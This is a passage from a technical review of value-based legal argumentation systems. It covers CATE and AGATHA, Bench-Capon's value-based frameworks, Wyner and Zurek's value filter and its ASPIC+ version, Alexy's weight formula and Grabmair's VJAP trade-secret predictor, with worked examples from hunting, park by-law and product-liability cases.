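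They tested CATE on American trade-secrets law, using 26 factors from CATO, a successor to HYPO. They assigned each factor to one of five values: honouring confidentiality agreements, making reasonable efforts to protect a secret, developing products by legitimate means, discouraging questionable means such as bribery, and the material worth of the secret. They acknowledge that they are not legal experts, but their values correspond closely to five issues that other researchers had found in the Uniform Trade Secrets Act and the Restatement of Torts, a scholarly summary of American law.

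Chorley and Bench-Capon built three theories by different methods and applied each in several ways. They used 14 of 32 cases, seven won by each side, to build and refine the theories, and kept the other 18 for testing.

| Theory | How they built it | Ranking it implies | Failures in the 18 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Took all the factors in four cases and inferred no more than those cases support | Mostly between sets of values, e.g. reasonable efforts above worth and questionable means combined | 3 to 8 |
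| Simple | Used the fewest factors that would cover the cases | Legitimate means, then reasonable efforts, then agreements | 4 to 7 |
| Value-driven | Chose a ranking first, then found cases to support it | Agreements, then legitimate means, then reasonable efforts, then the other two | 3 to 6 |

Each theory could classify all of the first 14 cases correctly when applied in at least one way. But the simple theory ranks confidentiality agreements below reasonable efforts, while the value-driven theory ranks them above.

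*Ecologix* shows how both can be right about the same decisions. The defendant knew that the information was confidential, which favours the plaintiff and concerns agreements. But the plaintiff had taken no security measures, and the defendant won. The simple theory therefore ranks reasonable efforts above agreements. It leaves out the plaintiff's waiver of confidentiality, which also concerns agreements but favours the defendant. When the waiver is included, agreements are on both sides and cancel out, so reasonable efforts can decide the case even if they rank lower. The same pattern appears in *Young*, where both fishermen could claim productivity.

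The failures in the table include cases where a theory gave no answer. Plaintiffs won 14 of the 18 test cases, so a program that always found for the plaintiff would have failed four times. Chorley and Bench-Capon report results for 24 combinations of theory, factors and method of application, and only four of them had fewer failures than that. For three of those four, they first adjusted by hand the order of factors that share a value, which cut the failures from 11 to three. A ranking of values does not supply that order, so these results are weak evidence that the ranking accounts for the correct predictions.

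They also tested more directly whether values can determine the importance of new factors. They built each theory from a few factors, then added all the rest and ranked those only by their values. With the value-driven theory, failures on the test cases fell by two under every method. Failures rose under three of the four methods with the safe theory, and under all four with the simple theory. Two of the theories also improved on the first 14 cases, which is part of the reason Chorley and Bench-Capon conclude that values help to explain the importance of factors. The test cases support that conclusion only for the value-driven theory.

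Results were much better when the values had numerical weights, so that several lesser values could outweigh a greater one. The theories then misclassified between one and five of the 32 cases, while always choosing the plaintiff would have misclassified 11. But the 32 cases include those used to build the theories, so these results probably overstate how well the theories would handle new ones.

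A later program, AGATHA, constructs theories automatically by searching through possible arguments. One version does this by playing both sides of a legal dispute. Bench-Capon reports in *HYPO'S Legacy* that AGATHA's theories were better than those people had built with CATE. This saves labour, but someone must still describe the cases in factors and link the factors to values. Chorley and Bench-Capon themselves warned that in case law a method can predict well and still produce bad legal explanations.

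### Extending a precedent to new factors

Values are attractive mainly because they reduce the number of comparisons courts have to make. CATO's 26 factors are divided equally between the parties, so each side has more than 8,000 possible combinations. These can be paired in about 67 million ways, too many for any body of precedent to cover. Five values form only 32 sets, which can be paired in about a thousand ways.

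Bench-Capon, Prakken and colleagues, in *Argument Schemes for Reasoning with Legal Cases Using Values* (2013), set out the reasoning as argument schemes, which are standard patterns of argument that an opponent can challenge in known ways. The simplest version has four:

- If a case contains a factor that favours a party, deciding for that party promotes the factor's value.
- If the winner of a precedent could claim one value and the loser a different one, the winner's value is preferred.
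- If the parties to a new case can claim different values, decide for the party whose value is preferred.
- An opponent can block either of the previous two arguments by showing that it overlooked a stronger value, held by the winner of the precedent or by the party it would make lose the new case.

In *Young*, the plaintiff says that a decision for him promotes productivity and a decision for Hitchens promotes less litigation, and he cites *Keeble* to show that productivity is preferred. Hitchens uses the fourth scheme to reply that he was earning his living too, so a decision for him also promotes productivity, which by Young's own argument is the stronger value. Productivity then favours neither side, and Hitchens wins because a decision for him also promotes less litigation. The 2013 paper leaves Keeble's land out of this example. Someone who thought the land decisive could use the fourth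 scheme against Young's reading of *Keeble*, but would have to show that property ranks above productivity.

The schemes are more useful when a new case has different factors from the precedent. In *Robinson*, one of the trade secret cases, the defendant had used deception, but the plaintiff had taken no security measures and lost. This suggests that reasonable efforts outrank the discouragement of questionable means. The same ranking would favour a defendant who bribed an employee to obtain a secret that the plaintiff had already disclosed in a public forum. Neither fact was present in *Robinson*, but bribery is a questionable means and public disclosure shows a lack of reasonable effort. *Ferranti* had both facts, along with others that helped the defendant, and the defendant won.

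The extension depends on how well the factors are grouped under values. Revealing a secret during business negotiations also counts against a plaintiff's efforts to protect it, but far less than publishing it does. If a program treats the two as equal, a ranking drawn from a case of publication may lead it to excuse bribery when the plaintiff only revealed the secret in negotiations. Bench-Capon and colleagues therefore offer versions of the schemes that distinguish strong from weak promotion of a value. These versions need many more precedents, because using two degrees for each of five values raises the number of possible comparisons from a thousand to about a million.

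### What the precedents leave open

The method starts from cases already described in factors, and describing them involves legal judgement. For example, a hunter's control over an animal increases as he sees it, flushes it from cover, wounds it and captures it. Bench-Capon and Sartor's factor for lack of possession in *Pierson* treats everything short of capture alike, although the judgment refers to animals "caught or mortally wounded". An analyst could instead have created a factor favouring any hunter who had begun a chase.

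The dissenting judge in *Pierson* thought fox hunting was useful enough for the law to protect it. If the analyst codes that view as a factor, Post has a value on his side, and the decision against him shows that less litigation outranks social utility. Under the original coding, the decision showed no preference. *Keeble* raises a similar problem because none of the four factors records that Hickeringill acted out of malice. A lawyer who thought the malice was decisive would deny that the case reveals anything about productivity.

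In the trade secret tests, a missing factor probably led most of the theories that used weights to misclassify *Mineral Deposits*, which the plaintiff won. Chorley and Bench-Capon believe that the court stressed a feature of the case that the factors did not adequately represent. They cite a commentary according to which the defendant could not reverse engineer a product that the plaintiff had loaned in confidence.

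Bench-Capon and colleagues reply that people can at least argue about a coding. A lawyer can read the judgment and object that a factor is missing or linked to the wrong value, which is much harder to do with numerical weights. This is a good defence of the method, but the argument must happen outside the program. As Bench-Capon notes, a system that starts from factors leaves such questions to the analyst. A trace that begins with "the plaintiff lacked possession" will not show why someone chose that description, so the analyst should record the passage of the judgment that supports it.

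Even when everyone accepts the coding, several rankings may fit the same cases. There are six ways to order productivity, property and less litigation. If the court compares the strongest values that the parties do not share, four of the six produce the right result in all three hunting cases, and only the two that put less litigation first fail. The park by-law has the same problem. An appeal decision that excused an ambulance crew is evidence that life outranks safety and quiet together, but not that safety outranks quiet. Further decisions may narrow the choice, although they may also introduce new factors and values. Until they do narrow it, ranking safety above quiet remains a policy choice, and the city's record should label it as one.

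The method also relies more on what courts decided than on the reasons they gave. Bench-Capon and Sartor look for the theory that best fits the whole body of cases, which may differ from what any of the judges wrote. They suggest requiring a theory to account for the judges' stated reasons as well. Otherwise, a derived ranking can help justify a new decision as consistent with the old ones, but it is poor evidence of why the judges decided as they did.

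Finally, values can change over time. English courts decided *Keeble* in 1707 and *Young* in 1844, and a New York court decided *Pierson* in 1805. A single theory of all three cases assumes that both countries ranked values the same way for well over a century. Bench-Capon and Sartor point out that even if the ranking stays the same, the facts that promote a value can change. Hunting may once have added to a country's production, but in a modern economy it may drive away walkers and wildlife watchers and cost hotels and guides their income. A factor that favors hunters in order to promote productivity would then reduce it. Bench-Capon and Sartor propose attaching dates to the links between factors and values, so that a theory can explain why courts decided similar cases differently at different times.

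Courts also introduce values that earlier judges did not discuss. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed police to search a car on the highway without a warrant. According to Bench-Capon, that decision did not mention privacy, which the Court stressed in a similar case in 1976. He warns that it may be a mistake to analyse old cases using factors that appeared later. Yet the 2013 paper, which he co-wrote, codes *Carroll* as a case in which urgency outweighed privacy. The paper also adds a value, the clarity of the law, to fit a 1991 decision with the earlier ones. This addition has textual support, because the Court had complained that its previous rule confused judges and police. Without such support, an analyst could reconcile almost any series of decisions by inventing a new value whenever one did not fit.

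## Using ranked values to select and defeat arguments

A ranking of values can determine which of two conflicting arguments a court accepts. It can also determine, at an earlier stage, which arguments a judge is prepared to construct. Most systems use values to choose between finished arguments. There are good legal reasons to prefer this approach, although it does not explain some of what judges do.

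### When an attack succeeds

*Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) set out an influential way to choose between conflicting arguments. It starts from Phan Minh Dung's model, which ignores the content of arguments and records only which ones attack which. In Dung's model, an accepted argument defeats every argument it attacks. This works for disputes about facts, but less well for a debate in which one side wants to raise taxes to promote equality and the other wants to cut them to promote enterprise. Both sides may agree about what the taxes would do, and even that equality and enterprise are both good, but they disagree about which matters more.

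Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation framework has five parts:

- a finite set of arguments
- a record of which arguments attack which
- a set of values
- a function, val, that gives each argument x the single value val(x) that accepting it would promote or defend
- a set of audiences, each with its own ordering of the values

With these parts in place, an attack can fail. For an audience p,

x defeats y if and only if x attacks y and p does not prefer val(y) to val(x).

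As with Bench-Capon and Sartor's rules, an attack succeeds in a tie, which occurs when the two arguments serve the same value or the audience has no preference between their values.

To work out what an audience should accept, a program first accepts every argument that nothing defeats. It rejects whatever those arguments defeat, then repeats both steps with the remaining arguments. If the audience ranks all the values, and no cycle of attacks consists only of arguments that share the same value, this gives exactly one set of accepted arguments.

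*Young v Hitchens*, the case of the two commercial fishermen, needs only three arguments:

- *a*: the plaintiff did not possess the fish, so he has no remedy (less litigation)
- *b*: the plaintiff was earning his living, so he should have a remedy (productivity)
- *c*: the defendant was earning his living too (productivity)

Arguments *a* and *b* attack each other, and *c* attacks *b*.

| Audience's ranking | Accepted without *c* | Accepted with *c* |
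|---|---|---|
| Less litigation above productivity | *a* | *a*, *c* |
| Productivity above less litigation | *b* | *a*, *c* |

The ranking decides the case unless *c* is present. Nothing attacks *c*, and because *c* and *b* serve the same value, no audience can protect *b* by preferring its value. Once *b* is defeated, nothing is left to attack *a*.

When Bench-Capon and Sartor derived this result from sets of values, they had to assume that a larger set beats a smaller one it contains. The framework doesn't need that assumption, but it depends on a similar judgement about the direction of one attack. If an analyst decided that *b* also attacks *c*, an audience that puts productivity first could defend either *b* alone or *a* and *c* together, and the case would again be undecided. Bench-Capon regards a cycle of attacks within a single value as a sure sign of flawed reasoning. The one-way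 attack seems right here, because *c* is only the argument that earning a living is no reason to favour the plaintiff, and nothing in *b* rebuts that.

Giving each argument a single value is more restrictive. In *Keeble*, the plaintiff could rely on both his livelihood and his land, but as separate arguments, each is weighed against *a* on its own. The framework therefore cannot represent a court that ranks reducing litigation above productivity and above property individually, but below the two together, unless the designer adds a combined value to the ranking.

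An argument can also survive when its attack on another argument fails. Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, discusses Hal, a diabetic who loses his insulin by accident and, about to fall into a coma, takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic. One argument is that a person may use someone else's property to save his life. A second argument, based on the value of property, is that anyone who infringes another person's property rights should compensate them. The second attacks the first, but an audience that ranks life above property can accept both and conclude that Hal was justified in taking the insulin but owes Carla for it. A program that deleted the lower-ranked value would also lose the conclusion that Hal owes Carla compensation.

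### Results that do not depend on the ranking

Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience should accept it, and subjectively acceptable if at least one should. An argument that no audience should accept is indefensible. In *Young*, both *a* and *b* are subjectively acceptable until *c* appears, which makes *a* objectively acceptable and *b* indefensible.

An advocate therefore does better to answer an argument by appealing to the opponent's own value, as Hitchens could, because that answer works for any judge. The success of an answer that appeals to a different value depends on how the judge ranks the two values.

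However, "objective" means only that the ranking makes no difference, given these arguments, attacks and labels. If an analyst had labelled *c* with "freedom to compete" instead of productivity, an audience that put productivity first could accept *b*, and *a* would no longer be objectively acceptable. If every argument has a value of its own, no argument that is attacked can be objectively acceptable, so a designer who divides values finely enough can make any dispute look like a matter of preference.

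The same test can separate the parts of a decision that rest on law from those that rest on policy. In the park, where precedent puts life first but leaves the order of safety and quiet to the city, the program can run each case under both orderings. The ambulance driver owes nothing under either. If a maintenance cart beeps loudly as it reverses, there is an argument for fining its driver to protect quiet and another for excusing her because the beeping protects walkers. The result depends on whether the city ranks quiet or safety higher, and the city should tell her so. Bench-Capon recognises this intermediate status, in which people can agree on an argument while disagreeing about how to rank some of the values.

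Guessing the ranking of values from the result is risky. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) gives an example with six arguments about a city development. One sustainability argument is attacked by another, which only an economic argument can defeat. A second economic argument attacks the first economic argument, and only a traffic argument can defeat the second. The original sustainability argument therefore succeeds with just one audience, which ranks traffic first, economics second and sustainability last. An official who told the argument's supporters that they had won because the city cares most about sustainability would be wrong about the ranking.

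These questions are harder to compute when the program must consider more orderings. Dunne and Bench-Capon, in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems*, note that efficient methods exist for a single fixed audience but that other natural questions remain hard. With k values there are k! complete orderings (k × (k − 1) × … × 1). Deciding whether at least one of them supports an argument is NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed ordering, but no known method finds a supporting one in polynomial time in every case. Deciding whether all of them support the argument is co-NP-complete. A program can quickly confirm that a given ordering does not support the argument, but there may be no quick way to show that no such ordering exists.

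Researchers had conjectured that the problem would become easy if no value had more than two arguments. Kim and colleagues proved that it stays hard, even when only one attack in the framework joins arguments with the same value. It becomes tractable if the arguments also divide into two groups with no attacks inside either group. It can also be solved in linear time if the network formed by attacks and shared values is close enough to a tree.

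These results matter less for law than they might seem to. For a small framework, a computer could check all of the about 3.6 million orderings of ten values, because each check is fast, although Kim and colleagues call this impractical. Checking the 1.3 trillion orderings of fifteen values would be much harder. The trade secret experiments used five values, which have 120 orderings, and precedents would rule out some of those. A city that has approved a single ordering needs only one check to decide a case.

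### Values that limit what a judge will argue

Value-based frameworks explain why judges disagree about which argument wins, but not why judges who agree on the result so often give different reasons for it. *On Legal Teleological Reasoning* (Wyner and Zurek, 2023) proposes a model called Value-based Formal Reasoning, in which judges draw on the same pool of facts and rules but each uses only the propositions compatible with their values.

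Each judge has a threshold for every value, which shows how important that value is to them. Each judge also gives every proposition a weight on every value. A proposition is usable only if it meets all the thresholds:

usable(j) = {p : for every value v, weight(j, v, p) is not below threshold(j, v)}

A question mark in place of a weight means the value is irrelevant to the proposition, so the proposition passes automatically. A judge can build an argument only if every proposition in it, including the conclusion, is usable.

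Their example is *Escola v Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting away bottles of Coca-Cola when one exploded in her hand and cut it deeply. The California Supreme Court decided in her favour in 1944. (Wyner and Zurek describe it as a US Supreme Court case, but they cite California's reports.) Chief Justice Phil Gibson wrote for the majority that the company had controlled the bottle when it was filled, which was when the alleged negligence occurred, even though it no longer did when the bottle exploded. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted a rule of strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries its products cause to consumers even if nobody proves negligence.

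Wyner and Zurek first model two judges, three propositions and two values. The headings below give each judge's thresholds.

| Proposition | A: responsibility (3) | A: public good (1) | B: responsibility (2) | B: public good (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers are better prepared to handle the costs of injury | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| The defendant had control at the time of the alleged negligence | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
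| The manufacturer should compensate the harm | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Judge A cannot use the proposition about costs, because it scores 1 on responsibility and he requires 3. Judge B cannot use the proposition about control, because it scores 1 on the public good and she requires 3. Both can use the conclusion, so they vote the same way for different reasons, much as Gibson and Traynor did. Neither argument attacks the other, so a value-based framework would have no conflict to resolve.

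In *Values and Factor Ascription Arguments*, Wyner, Zurek and Bench-Capon (2024) also apply the idea to split decisions, where judges disagree about the outcome.

This is a plausible account of how judges differ, but *Escola* is weak evidence for it, since Wyner and Zurek chose the numbers to illustrate the method. Judge A's threshold for responsibility could be 2 instead of 3 without changing anything, so nobody could recover the number from his opinion. In a fuller version of the example, with three judges and six propositions, a new Judge D gives Traynor's reasons and Judge B joins the majority. She now relies on the proposition about control that her threshold had excluded, and Wyner and Zurek give no new weights to explain the change. They may have just relabelled the judges, but a model with this many adjustable numbers can be made to fit almost any set of opinions.

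### The filter in ASPIC+

The 2023 model does not specify how arguments attack each other. *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+* (Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, 2024) fills this gap by adding the filter to ASPIC+, a widely used framework that builds arguments from premises and rules. Premises are either axioms, which no argument can attack, or ordinary premises, which an argument can attack by concluding that they are false. Rules are either strict, which means they always hold, or defeasible. An argument can attack a defeasible rule's conclusion or the rule's use in a particular case.

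Wallner and colleagues apply the value filter only to ordinary premises and defeasible rules. An agent loses a defeasible rule if the rule's name, its conclusion or any of its conditions fails a threshold. Axioms and strict rules are exempt because if one agent could filter out an axiom that another kept, the two would hold contradictory axioms, and ASPIC+ cannot represent an attack between them.

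When an ordinary premise fails the filter, the program replaces it with its negation, so that the agent can argue against others who rely on the premise. Wallner and colleagues prove that the agent will then always accept the negation.

For Judge B from the table, this strangely turns a reluctance to rest the decision on a fact into a finding that the fact is false. If "the defendant had control" is an ordinary premise, in the 2023 model she merely decides without it, but in the ASPIC+ version she holds that the defendant did *not* have control.

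Wallner and colleagues seem to want something more moderate. In their example, someone argues that we should kill half the human race to avoid overpopulation. They say a person can accept the truth of the premises and the rule but still reject the argument as illegitimate. This distinction is sensible, but adding the negation removes it.

### What a court may select by value

Wyner and Zurek say that their model describes how judges reason and doesn't prescribe how they should. The difference matters once a city builds the model into a program that decides cases, because the program's thresholds then determine what happens to people.

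A court that has found a fact has no authority to drop it because it doesn't suit the judge's values, though judges may well overlook such facts. Bench-Capon builds a similar principle into value-based frameworks. In the insulin case, somebody might object that Hal endangered Carla's life by using insulin she needed, and Hal could reply that she had plenty. Bench-Capon argues that the objector cannot escape this reply by ranking life above facts. To implement this in a program, Bench-Capon gives each factual argument the value the audience ranks highest, so that no ranking can block its attack. An opponent can still attack it with another factual argument, for instance that Hal could not have known how much insulin Carla had.

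Courts do exclude evidence for the sake of a value, as when they refuse to hear a confession that the police obtained by threats. This differs from a judge's private threshold because a general rule requires the exclusion, the judge has to apply the rule openly, and it operates before the court has found the fact.

The filter on conclusions is at least as troubling, because it can make a judge prejudge the case. If Judge A's threshold for responsibility were 4, the proposition that the manufacturer should compensate Escola would fail it, and he could not construct any argument for her, whatever she proved.

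Some parts of an argument are still properly open to selection by value:

| Part of the argument | What a value may do |
|---|---|
| A fact the court has found | Nothing; only evidence or an appeal can displace it |
| A fact in dispute | Nothing directly; the evidence and the burden of proof settle it |
| A binding rule | Support an exception or a narrower reading, which must appear as an argument |
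| The legal description of a fact | Favour one description where the wording and precedents allow several |
| A rule that no authority has yet adopted or rejected | Count for or against it, if the court has power to develop the law |
| The outcome | Nothing directly; it has to follow from the rest |

The filter is most useful for deciding how the law should describe a fact. Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Argument Schemes for Factor Ascription*, separate reasoning with factors into two stages, in which a court decides which factors are present and then weighs them. Post's chase after the fox was a fact, but whether a chase amounts to possession is a question about what the law should protect, and a judge who cares about avoiding litigation has a legitimate reason to say that it doesn't. Traynor's view of the public good was also relevant to strict liability, because he was proposing what the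 rule should be. A program that issues park fines has no power to develop the law, so it should choose only among the descriptions its council has approved.

A designer can build these limits into the ASPIC+ version. Undisputed facts can be axioms. Disputed facts should remain ordinary premises, because the parties must be able to attack them with evidence, but they can carry a question mark for every value so that no threshold excludes them. Binding rules need the same protection, which the designer can provide by putting question marks on each rule's name, conditions and conclusion. This exempts the rules from the filter but keeps them defeasible. They should not be strict, because no one could then argue for an exception for ambulances.

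Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) use a similar design for household robots in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*. They recommend making non-moral facts axioms, so that only moral premises are open to challenge. In their example, a robot knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell another person, such as the smoker's partner. The axioms cover who owns the information, who would receive it and whether the smoker consented. The smoker's interest in privacy has a weight of 3 and the partner's interest in autonomy has a weight of 2. Both meet the threshold of 2, so both produce arguments. The privacy argument wins because it has more weight, so the robot stays silent.

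The robot therefore uses its values twice, first to filter premises and then to settle the conflict between arguments. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues also make the value part of each moral premise, whereas Wallner and colleagues treat values as private to the agent. Stating the value in the premise is much better for a legal system, because both arguments remain in the trace when an attack fails, and the losing party can see that her argument failed against one with a higher-ranked value. If a private filter removes a premise instead, the trace shows neither her argument nor why it is missing. A city that uses a filter should therefore have the program record each excluded proposition with the value, weight and threshold that excluded it.

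But explicit weights don't make the result fair. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues warn that agents could manipulate their own weights to control which arguments win. Parties to a lawsuit would have a strong incentive to do this, so someone other than the parties has to set the weights and justify them.

### Arguing about the ranking

So far the ranking has come from outside the argument. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, for example, ranks the values in its dispute between a bank and a customer by what courts typically prioritise. The bank's lawyer might want to challenge that ranking, but an ordinary value-based framework gives her no way to do so.

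Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, turn the ranking into a set of arguments. They cite the philosopher John Searle, who thought it unrealistic to assume that people have their preferences ready before they reason. In their method, a preference attacks an attack. In the park example, the argument for a fine (safety) and the argument against it (life) attack each other. The preference "life above safety" stops the first argument's attack on the second from succeeding, and "safety above life" does the same to the opposite attack. The two preferences also attack each other, and an argument at a third level can favour one of them by selecting an audience.

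A lawyer could use the higher levels to argue from authority. She might cite the appeal decision that excused an ambulance crew to support "life above safety", and her opponent might reply that the decision concerned a different by-law. Five values give 20 such claims, which is manageable. Listing every complete ordering as a separate audience would add another 120 arguments, and that number grows factorially as values are added.

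Modgil and Bench-Capon also show how a ranking can emerge from a debate. They take three arguments that attack each other in a circle:

- *x* (life), which *y* attacks
- *y* (property), which *z* attacks
- *z* (property), which *x* attacks

In Dung's original model, none of the three arguments is acceptable. With values, *x* is objectively acceptable because it is acceptable under either ranking. If life ranks higher, the attack from *y* fails. If property ranks higher, *x* cannot defeat *z*, and *z* defeats *y*, which protects *x* from *y*'s attack.

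Earlier debate games nevertheless forced anyone defending *x* to commit to a ranking. In the new game, the defender first claims that life ranks above property, and the opponent can only reply that property ranks above life. The defender then withdraws her claim and relies on *z* to defeat *y*. To save *y*, the opponent would need the attack from *x* on *z* to succeed, but it fails under the ranking he has just asserted. The defender wins without committing to any ranking. To defend *y* instead, she would have had to maintain that life ranks above property, and her opponent could have kept disagreeing. A record of such a debate would show which value judgements the winner needed, so a judge who adopted her argument would not have to defend any others.

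The formalism allows further levels, at which people can argue about how to choose between audiences, and so on. In law, the argument has to end with an authoritative decision, such as a higher court's ruling or a choice that a statute leaves to the council. The program can show where the argument ended and who had the power to end it.

The parties may also disagree about whether an argument promotes its value. Verheij (2013), in *Arguments About Values*, points out that value-based frameworks assume that it does. His alternative is DefLog, a logic in which one can give reasons for and against the link between a reason and its conclusion. For example, if a witness says that Peter shot George, evidence that she is untrustworthy attacks the link between her testimony and the conclusion that he did. Verheij treats the claim that a decision promotes a value as a link of the same kind.

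Verheij applies this to the Dutch tax deduction for mortgage interest. A believer in free markets could object that the deduction inflates house prices and so demotes a free housing market. The VVD, a Dutch liberal party, long defended the deduction, and he suggests that a key reason was that it lowers taxes for people on high incomes. The deduction therefore promotes one value and demotes another.

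Verheij models the VVD's preference for low taxes as an argument against the claim that the deduction demotes a free market. This seems to confuse how values rank with whether a measure promotes or demotes them, because ranking low taxes higher does not change house prices. A legal reasoning system should keep these issues separate, since they need different support. Accident records can show whether banning delivery vans makes walkers safer, but whether that safety should outrank quiet is for the by-law, the courts and the council to settle. If the records show that the vans never endangered anyone, an argument for a fine based on safety fails under any ranking.

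### Panels with more than one ranking

Judges on a panel may still hold different values after deliberating. Wallner and colleagues define the panel's shared position as the arguments that every member accepts. This position can include a conclusion but not the arguments that defend it. In one of their examples, two agents both accept *d*, which *c* attacks. One rejects *c* because of *a*, and the other rejects it because of *b*. They share only *d*, so they have no common answer to *c*. Such a court has a result but no agreed reason for it, and a later litigant who raises *c* cannot predict how the court will respond.

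Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, examine two other ways to reach a collective position. The panel can combine its members' rankings into one and apply that, or it can vote separately on whether each attack succeeds. Voting on attacks seems closer to how lawyers argue, but the result may not match any ranking. Suppose three arguments in a hunting case, one for each value, all attack each other, and three judges rank the values as follows:

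- Judge 1: productivity, property, less litigation
- Judge 2: property, less litigation, productivity
- Judge 3: less litigation, productivity, property

By two votes to one, the productivity argument defeats the property argument, the property argument defeats the litigation argument, and the litigation argument defeats the productivity argument. The court as a whole can therefore accept none of the three, even though each judge's view is consistent. Lisowski and colleagues prove that no method of combining the attacks can meet certain natural requirements and also guarantee a result that some ranking would justify.

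Combining the rankings first avoids the circle, but it may produce a ranking that nobody holds. Lisowski and colleagues give an example in which three experts debate a ban on diesel cars. A value gets three points each time an expert ranks it first, two for second, one for third and none for last. The totals are seven for economic viability, five for social fairness, four for environmental responsibility and two for infrastructure efficiency. None of the experts ranked the values in that order. A court that justified its decision with such a ranking would be giving the parties a reason that none of its judges accepted. A program that advises a panel would do better to report the outcome under each judge's own ranking, and let the judges vote and write separately as they do now.

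## Weighing several values by degree

Ranking values leaves out how much of each is at stake. Suppose an ambulance is carrying a stable patient to hospital, and a short cut across the park would save thirty seconds and slightly reduce her already tiny risk of dying. The path is full of children leaving a concert. Ranking life above safety favours the short cut, because no loss of safety can outweigh even a small gain for life. The city could write exceptions for stable patients and for concerts, but a patient's stability and a crowd's density both vary by degree.

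Trade-secrets law has the same problem. Bench-Capon and Atkinson write in *Lessons From Implementing Factors with Magnitude* that courts have tended to favour the plaintiff when the defendant used questionable means. They add that this preference cannot be absolute, since a court might overlook mild deception if anyone could have read the secret on Wikipedia.

### Alexy's weight formula

Many constitutional courts handle such conflicts with a proportionality test. When a measure restricts a right, the court asks whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it can achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would do as well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. A court can often answer the third question without comparing values. If the driver could have arrived just as fast by an empty side path, driving through the crowd was unnecessary, and the court doesn't have to weigh the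 patient's risk against the children's.

The last question does require a comparison. Robert Alexy wrote a formula for it, which influenced the program that Grabmair (2016) describes in *Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes*. For two competing principles i and j:

weight of i against j = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

I is the severity of the interference with the principle, W is the principle's abstract weight (its weight apart from any particular case), and R is the reliability of the factual assumptions about the interference. Principle i prevails if the result is above 1, and principle j prevails if it is below 1.

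Alexy grades interference with a right as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). For example, he regards a duty to print health warnings on tobacco as a light interference with the producers' freedom to do business, and a total ban as a serious one. The grades double at each step because Alexy thinks a right gains more and more strength as the interference with it grows. He rates the reliability of an assumption as 1 if it is certain, 1/2 if it is plausible and 1/4 if it is merely not evidently false.

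Suppose now that the patient is seriously ill. Keeping the ambulance out of the park would interfere seriously with the protection of her life (4), but it is only plausible that the detour would have put her in danger (1/2). Letting the ambulance through would interfere moderately with the walkers' safety (2), and nobody doubts that the path was crowded (1). If both principles have the same abstract weight w, then

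(4 × w × 1/2) / (2 × w × 1) = 1

This is a stalemate, which Alexy leaves to the legislature's discretion. If hospital records show that the danger was certain, the result is 2 and the patient's life prevails. If a doctor testifies that the danger was barely conceivable, reliability falls to 1/4, the result is 1/2, and the walkers' safety prevails. The city's lawyer could get the same result from the original evidence by persuading the court that driving through a crowd of children is a serious interference rather than a moderate one.

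A ranking of values can still supply the formula's abstract weights. If life has an abstract weight of 4 and safety has 2, the result changes from 1, a stalemate, to 2, in the patient's favour. Stalemates are common when the abstract weights are equal, since 19 of the 81 possible combinations of the other four inputs give exactly 1.

The choice of scale can also decide a case. If light, moderate and serious were scored 1, 2 and 3, the original example would give (3 × 1/2) / (2 × 1) = 0.75, and the walkers would win even though the facts and the values are unchanged. Grabmair's description of the formula as a "metaphorical quantitative model" therefore seems right. The formula is a good checklist of what the parties should argue about, but a program that relied on its arithmetic would sometimes decide cases by an arbitrary choice of numbers.

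### Learning weights from decided cases

One response is to derive the numbers from past decisions. Grabmair's program, VJAP, predicts the outcome of trade secret cases and generates written arguments for its predictions. One example is *Dynamics*, a case the defendant won. The plaintiff had a unique product and a nondisclosure agreement with the defendant, and it had restricted who could access its information. But the agreement did not specify what was confidential, and the plaintiff had disclosed the information in a public forum.

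Grabmair links factors to four values: the plaintiff's interests in property and in confidentiality, and the public's interests in fair competition and in using public information. A factor can make an interest more or less legitimate, protect or waive it, or show that the defendant did or did not interfere with it. The disclosure in *Dynamics* waives both of the plaintiff's interests and strengthens the public's. Each effect has a weight between 0 and 1, and the model has 55 such weights.

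VJAP then builds a graph of arguments, working backwards from the plaintiff's claim. Under rules Grabmair took from the Restatement of Torts, the plaintiff must show that the information was valuable, that it kept the information secret, that the defendant used it, and that the defendant either breached a confidence or used improper means. When an issue has factors on both sides, each party argues that the effects in its favour outweigh those against it. A party can also argue that its strength on one issue makes up for its weakness on another. In *Dynamics*, the defendant argues that the plaintiff did so little to protect the secret that the court should also treat the information as lacking value, even though the product was unique.

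Each party looks for a precedent with the same trade-off between effects, even if the precedent involves different factors. Bribing an employee and using invasive techniques to obtain information both violate fair competition, so a case about one can support an argument about the other. The opponent can reply by pointing out how the cases differ.

VJAP next calculates a confidence value for each argument. If the effects that favour the plaintiff on an issue add up to 1.2 and those that favour the defendant add up to 0.8, the plaintiff's argument about that trade-off has a confidence of 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.8) = 0.6, before VJAP adds any support from precedent. The program then passes these values up the graph. A rule that requires several conditions takes the lowest of their confidences, and a rule that requires any one of them takes the highest. When arguments conflict, VJAP divides the confidence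 on one side by the total for both, and for some questions it counts only each side's strongest argument. It predicts that the plaintiff will win if the final value is above 0.5.

VJAP finds the weights by simulated annealing. It starts with random weights and checks how many known outcomes they predict. It then changes one weight at random and checks again. It keeps any change that does not reduce accuracy, and occasionally keeps one that does, so that it doesn't get stuck on weights that are better than similar sets but not the best overall.

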